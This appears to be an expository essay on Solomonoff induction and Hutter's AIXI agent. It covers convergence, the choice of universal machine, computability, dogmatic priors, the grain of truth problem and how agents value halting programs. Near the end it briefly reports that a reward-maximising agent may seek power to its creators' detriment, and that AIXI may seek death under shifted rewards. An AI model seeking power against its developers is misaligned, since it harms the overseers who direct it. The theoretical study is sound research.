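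Leike and Hutter show that M can react in the same way. They construct a universal predictor with nearly all its weight on three sequences. An endless run of things that are neither black nor ravens gets 1/2, an endless run of black ravens gets 1/4, and one black raven followed only by non-black ravens gets almost 1/4. The initial probability that all ravens are black is therefore about 75 per cent. Seeing a black raven first rules out the first sequence and leaves the other two about equally likely, so the probability falls to about 50 per cent.

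This example relies on a specially chosen machine, but violations of the criterion occur with every universal machine. On any computable sequence without non-black ravens, the belief falls infinitely often under unnormalised M but only finitely often under normalised M. The difference comes from programs that stop printing. These programs count in favour of the generalisation because they never print a white raven, and each further observation eliminates some of them. Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that the criterion is false as a general rule for Bayesians, and Good's example is enough to support that conclusion. Rejecting the criterion removes one step in the argument for the paradox, but does not establish how much, if at all, a green apple raises M's belief.

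### The choice of machine

Several of these answers hold only up to a constant that depends on the universal machine, and the constant can be large. Hutter's 2007 paper treats a constant of 100 as reasonable, and "maybe even 2³⁰", which is over a billion. If the description of the true environment were 2³⁰ bits longer on one machine than on another, the bound on M's total squared error would grow by more than 700 million. Laplace's example of 5,000 years of sunrises has only 1,826,213 observations, so the bound would not constrain M's predictions of them. For any short data string and any continuation, there is also a universal machine whose version of M predicts that continuation.

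Hutter replies that real forecasters rarely start from nothing. They can put all their background knowledge, or even the whole of science, in front of the new data and let M continue the combined string. They can also measure complexity relative to that knowledge, so that theories close to known ones get short descriptions. He argues that with so much data, reasonable machines will give similar predictions. The claim has to be limited to reasonable machines because the combined string is still finite, and someone could design a machine to continue it in any way.

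Rathmanner and Hutter therefore want to exclude unnatural machines, such as a computer with a long arbitrary number built into its hardware. They propose to call a machine natural if a short program on an agreed reference machine can interpret its programs. But there is no agreed reference machine, and they admit that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They suggest that the exact choice matters little as long as the machine is intuitively natural. Hutter included the search for natural machines in his 2009 list of open problems.

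Sterkenburg doubts that the theory can help us choose a universal machine. Every universal predictor converges in every computable environment, so convergence gives no reason to prefer one machine to another. He thinks any further argument for a particular machine would look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias, which a universal method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Putnam's argument and limit-computability

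In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no formal method of induction could meet two plausible demands at once: to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, but the argument applies to any predictor. In Sterkenburg's simplified version, we take a computable predictor and build a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step we calculate the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 and choose a symbol to which it gives at most 1/2. Since the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, but the predictor never converges on it.

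This argument does not apply to M because M is not computable. M's probabilities for whole strings are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, M(xa)/M(x), and this ratio may rise or fall as the approximations improve. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, contains the first proof that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable.

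Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions from below. We could then write 1s until the program shows that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and M converges on it. We would then write a 0 and repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M infinitely often assigns the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2, which contradicts its convergence on all computable sequences.

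M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Normalising the predictions doesn't change this, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). A forecaster with a deadline has to stop the calculation early. Sterkenburg argues that if the forecaster uses a computable rule to choose when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

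Rathmanner and Hutter see little practical difference between an incomputable method and one that would take far too long. Perfect chess, for example, would require searching more possible games than there are atoms in the universe, yet programs that search a small part of the tree beat world champions. The comparison is fair for today's computers, but a complete search of the chess tree would take a known, finite number of steps, whereas no number of steps is certain to give M's prediction to a required accuracy.

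In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth combined the two difficulties into a dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection about machines by saying that predictors based on different machines converge to the same predictions. They answer the objection about computability by saying that people can use a computable approximation. But two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions, even when the source is computable, so defenders cannot give both answers.

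For example, the earlier mixture of "always 1" and a fair coin never learns the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. A mixture that also includes the alternating source soon predicts every symbol almost with certainty, so the two will never agree, however long the sequence. Approximations do agree in the long run on any source that they all include, but as in ordinary Bayesian statistics, this guarantee holds only if the chosen class contains the true source.

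### An ideal for machine learning

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard'" for practical systems, and Hutter has adopted the phrase. Rathmanner and Hutter list several methods they regard as approximations of the theory. One is *context tree weighting*, which predicts the next symbol from the last few. It averages over all tree-shaped models up to a chosen depth, giving simpler trees more weight. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with depth, yet the method calculates the average exactly and quickly. Other researchers measured how similar two objects are by using ordinary file compression in place of Kolmogorov complexity, and used this measure to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA.

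Sterkenburg questions whether such successes count in favour of M. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal machine and limits on computation, so being an approximation of M is no evidence of how good a method is. A computable approximation also no longer converges in every computable environment, the property that was supposed to make M the ideal.

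He also argues that dominance explains why M has this property, and that simplicity adds nothing to the explanation. One can define exactly the same set of universal predictors by feeding the machines flips of a biased coin instead of a fair one. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a program of ten heads has probability 0.35 and a program of a single tail only 0.1. Shorter programs are then not always more probable, but the predictors still dominate and converge.

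Hutter's bounds give simplicity a larger role than this suggests, because they are lower for simpler environments. Simplicity affects how fast M learns, but not whether it converges. That speed in turn depends on the choice of machine, so Sterkenburg's point remains strong for anyone looking for practical advice.

Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to recent work on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly, and they saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg finds this bias interesting but sees no reason to treat it as an approximation of a single universal notion of simplicity. He recommends asking which data suit the bias and which do not.

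### Neural networks trained on a universal machine's output

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues tried to approximate M more directly. They trained neural networks to predict sequences generated by a universal machine, with limits on the length and running time of its programs. Training minimised log loss, so a network that minimised it perfectly would make the same predictions as the Bayes mixture over the sources in its training data. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new source only by reading the sequence so far. Loosening the limits and enlarging the network would, in principle, bring its predictions closer to M.

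Real networks fall short of the minimum, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this matters. They consider a predictor whose expected total log loss, averaged over the training sources, exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most η bits. Averaged over sources in the same way, its total squared error is then at most η ln 2 higher than the mixture's. In a single environment of weight w, however, the total squared error can be as high as about

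1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For an environment with weight 2^(−20) and a shortfall of η = 0.01 bits, this limit is about 11,500, compared with about 14 for the exact mixture. The average increase is below 0.01.

Li and Teng also show that the term η/w is unavoidable. For example, a predictor might guess at random for 10,000 symbols after an opening that has a probability of only 2^(−20) under the mixture. This adds less than 0.01 bits to its average loss, because the opening is so rare. But if the true source produces a sequence with this opening, all 10,000 predictions are poor. With the universal weights, errors of order η · 2^(K(μ)) occur for infinitely many environments. A learned predictor can therefore have a very low average loss and still predict a rare source badly.

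The choice of machine also matters more for such predictors. If two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, training on one and testing on the other can multiply the effect of η in Li and Teng's bound by up to 4^c, or about a million when c = 10. For the exact mixture, the same change adds only an amount proportional to c. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare families of sources a larger share of the training data. If a family gets a share λ, the extra error averaged over that family is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was originally. But someone then has to decide which families are important, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to make such decisions unnecessary.

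## Why Hutter's theory of agents rests on universal prediction

Hutter's loss bound does not cover decisions that affect what happens next. For example, the wrong treatment can kill a patient, and one bad move can lose a game of chess. Hutter calls an environment passive if actions do not influence it and reactive if they do. His agent, AIXI, extends universal prediction to reactive environments.

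### From prediction to AIXI

In each cycle k, the agent takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. In chess, the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles.

For an agent that knows the environment μ, decision theory already has an answer, which Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s. The calculation runs backwards from the last cycle. For every possible history, it finds the last action with the highest expected reward, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. Hutter's idea was to keep this calculation and replace the unknown μ with Solomonoff's mixture, extended so that its predictions depend on the agent's actions. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, he writes the result in one line:

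a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…a_m) = o₁r₁…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for the universal machine U and represents one possible environment, which takes in actions and prints observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) of all programs that would print a given series of observations and rewards in response to a given series of actions. This sum is M with actions added. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that contradict its experience from this sum. The square bracket contains the rewards still to come. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action. They alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then.

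Suppose each action is a guess at the next symbol of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the class contains only passive environments, whose symbols don't depend on the guesses, each guess affects only its own reward. The chain of maxima and sums then splits into separate choices, and the best guess is always the symbol with the highest probability under M. Hutter states the general result that AIXI reduces to Solomonoff's predictor in passive environments.

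Like M, AIXI is incomputable. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which outperforms every agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps. But its running time is of order t · 2^l, and 2^l is already about 10³⁰ when l is 100.

### Two doors

Part of the convergence theorem still holds for AIXI, whose predictions about the results of its own actions converge to the true probabilities. Its estimate of the reward it will earn if it keeps following its current policy also converges. But AIXI gets no data about actions it never takes, so its beliefs about them may stay wrong forever. A passive predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted.

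Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never return. Behind one door it earns a reward of 1 in every cycle, and behind the other it earns nothing. The good door is on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B. An agent that knows which environment it is in earns 1,000 in 1,000 cycles. An agent that does not know must choose before it has any evidence. If it goes left with probability p, it expects to earn 1,000p in A and 1,000(1 − p) in B, so in at least one of them it expects to fall short of the informed agent by 500 or more. This shortfall grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime. By contrast, a predictor with two deterministic candidates of equal weight makes at most log₂ 2 = 1 error, however long the sequence.

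The agent learns just as fast as the predictor. It can tell from its first reward which environment it is in, and from then on it forecasts every reward correctly. But this knowledge is useless if the agent has already gone through the wrong door.

Hutter argues that failing at a task should not count against AIXI if no policy (a rule that gives an action for every history) can solve it. He therefore looks for relative guarantees that if some policy does well in every environment in a class, the Bayesian agent for that class will too. Such guarantees exist for some classes without traps, where the agent can always get back to any situation. The class of all computable environments includes the two doors, so no policy does well in every environment in that class and the guarantee doesn't apply to AIXI.

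### Hutter's 28 open problems

Hutter wrote the 2009 paper to take stock half a century after Solomonoff's first work and a decade after he began his own work on agents. He left out technical questions of doubtful wider significance. Twelve of the paper's 28 problems concern induction, including the philosophical puzzles, natural machines, selected bits and Martin-Löf convergence. Nine concern the optimality of AIXI, four are about whether AIXI is the only agent of its kind, and three are about defining and measuring intelligence.

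He also roughly ranked all 28 by importance, time required and difficulty. The table shows seven of them, with 1 being the most important, most time-consuming or hardest.

| Problem | Importance | Time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth: agents that learn about each other | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Natural universal machines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A practical measure of intelligence | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| What optimality means for an agent | 4 | 17 | 12 |
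| The black-raven paradox | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Using AIXI for prediction | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Dependence of AIXI on its parameters | 28 | 18 | 24 |

Hutter's rankings do not quite fit his text, where he calls the meaning of optimality the most important and probably the hardest question about AIXI's optimality. He ranked the question of AIXI's parameters, which include its lifetime and its universal machine, last, although he discussed the choice of machine mainly under natural machines, which he ranked second. He expected the parameters to make no essential difference, but six years later he helped prove that the choice of machine can be decisive.

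### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They discount later rewards so that the total is finite, and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they add an environment to the mixture and give it almost all the weight. This environment behaves exactly like the original mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates, an outcome they call hell.

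While the agent follows the policy, the added environment and the original mixture make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If the added environment has 100 times the weight of the original mixture, the expected reward for departing from the policy is at most 1/101, or about 1 per cent, of the maximum. AIXI will therefore keep following the policy as long as it expects this to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum.

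The universal machine behind this prior needs only about seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs. Those bits raise the limit on a predictor's errors in a deterministic environment by at most seven, but they can permanently stop an agent from exploring. Requiring short translations in both directions between a machine and an agreed reference machine would not exclude such priors, because a simple policy takes few bits to describe.

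Two of the arguments for AIXI's optimality fail as a result. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, using Solomonoff's weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine, but it can score close to the minimum if they use different ones. With some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

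The other argument was that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is. For any policy and any rival, there is a first history after which the two act differently. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. A program can compute this environment even if the policy is incomputable, because it only has to store a finite history and one action. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good as the policy in every environment.

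Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. The only objective standard they found that an agent can meet is weak asymptotic optimality, which requires the average shortfall from the best achievable reward to shrink to zero over time. AIXI does not meet this standard, but BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's agent with added exploration, does. But the best achievable reward depends on where the agent already is, so an agent behind the wrong door has no shortfall. Meeting the standard can also require actions that the agent considers very dangerous.

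The dogmatic prior also bears on whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's scheme does. In 2009 Hutter had only a weak bound for a very restricted case. Leike and Hutter consider a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than random guessing would. If only the next reward counts, AIXI does predict well, because no threat about later rewards can influence its choice. AIXI can therefore fail to match Solomonoff's scheme with an arbitrary machine and a longer horizon, but the counterexample does not settle the question for natural machines.

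### Agents that learn about each other

The problem Hutter ranked first arises when AIXI's environment contains another AIXI. The convergence theorem requires the true environment to be in the class of environments AIXI considers, but an environment containing a second AIXI is generally outside that class because AIXI is incomputable. Hutter thought a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

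The grain of truth problem takes its name from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about Bayesian players in a game that repeats forever. If each player's prior gives positive weight (a "grain of truth") to the strategies the others actually use, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

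Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, destroys this property.

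Their general solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program print 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs may flip coins and consult the same oracle, so agents can use it to predict agents that are predicting them. A program could query the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to print 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with a random answer.

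The class of environments that programs can compute with the oracle's help contains its own Bayes mixture. Its environments can also include agents that act optimally under that mixture, so Bayesian agents of equal power can have a grain of truth about each other. Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A program builds ever longer tables of approximate answers and backtracks whenever a table becomes inconsistent, and every entry eventually stops changing.

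A grain of truth is not enough if the agents do not know which game they are playing. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors. The first player repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and wins only a third of the rounds. The second player could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but its prior makes it expect disaster if it changes its play.

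*Thompson sampling* solves this problem. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The randomness makes it explore. If all agents do this in an unknown computable game, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They supplied a solution for Bayesian players who know the game, and showed that all the strategies involved can be limit-computable. They also explained why older impossibility proofs do not apply. One proof, by John Nachbar, requires that for every randomised strategy,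 the class contains a deterministic strategy that chooses only actions to which the randomised one gives more than a fixed minimum probability. With a reflective oracle, this condition fails for some randomised strategies.

The solution depends on every player using the same reflective oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They think it is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts its own behaviour, and perhaps for members of a common culture. The work is a convincing answer to the mathematical question of whether such a class exists, but it does not explain how independently built agents would come to share an oracle.

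A larger change is to make the agent part of what it predicts. Hutter had already suggested, in his 2009 list, treating the agent's actions as random variables under a universal distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each candidate hypothesis is a whole universe that contains the agent. The paper again uses reflective oracles to obtain a grain of truth.

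Self-prediction changes what such agents do. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so Solomonoff induction gives it more weight, and an agent's own choice becomes evidence about what others will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent that reasons this way expects the copy to match its choice, and so cooperates. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because the agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, in which the best action is the one that would be the best news about the world. Readers who think only causal effects should count will not accept cooperation here as rational.

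### Death or ignorance

When a program stops printing, some probability goes missing. A reflective oracle fills it in, while AIXI's ordinary mixture leaves it missing, as M does. But an agent has to assign a value to the missing probability, and that value can change its decisions.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that AIXI behaves as if the missing probability were the chance of entering a state of death with reward 0 forever, although the model specifies no such reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the implicit reward for death at 0, so death becomes at least as good as any life and the agent may seek it.

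In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. They propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance, so that it could belong to any continuation. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, and the agent values a policy by its lowest expected reward across the set.

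If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives 0 forever, just as death does. Otherwise they can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end means death. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that it will still receive at least 1 in the cycle where the interaction ends and in every later cycle, because no reward in this example is below 1. This adds another 2/3, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes the better one.

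Wyeth and Hutter use the same framework to replace rewards with a more general utility function over whole histories, partly because an agent that maximises rewards may seek power to its creators' detriment. The function has to be continuous, which means that events in the distant future matter less and less, because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, with no discount for delay, waiting one more cycle is always better.

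The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below, which can fail under the death reading when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest instead looking for a well-founded way to normalise, as Solomonoff did.
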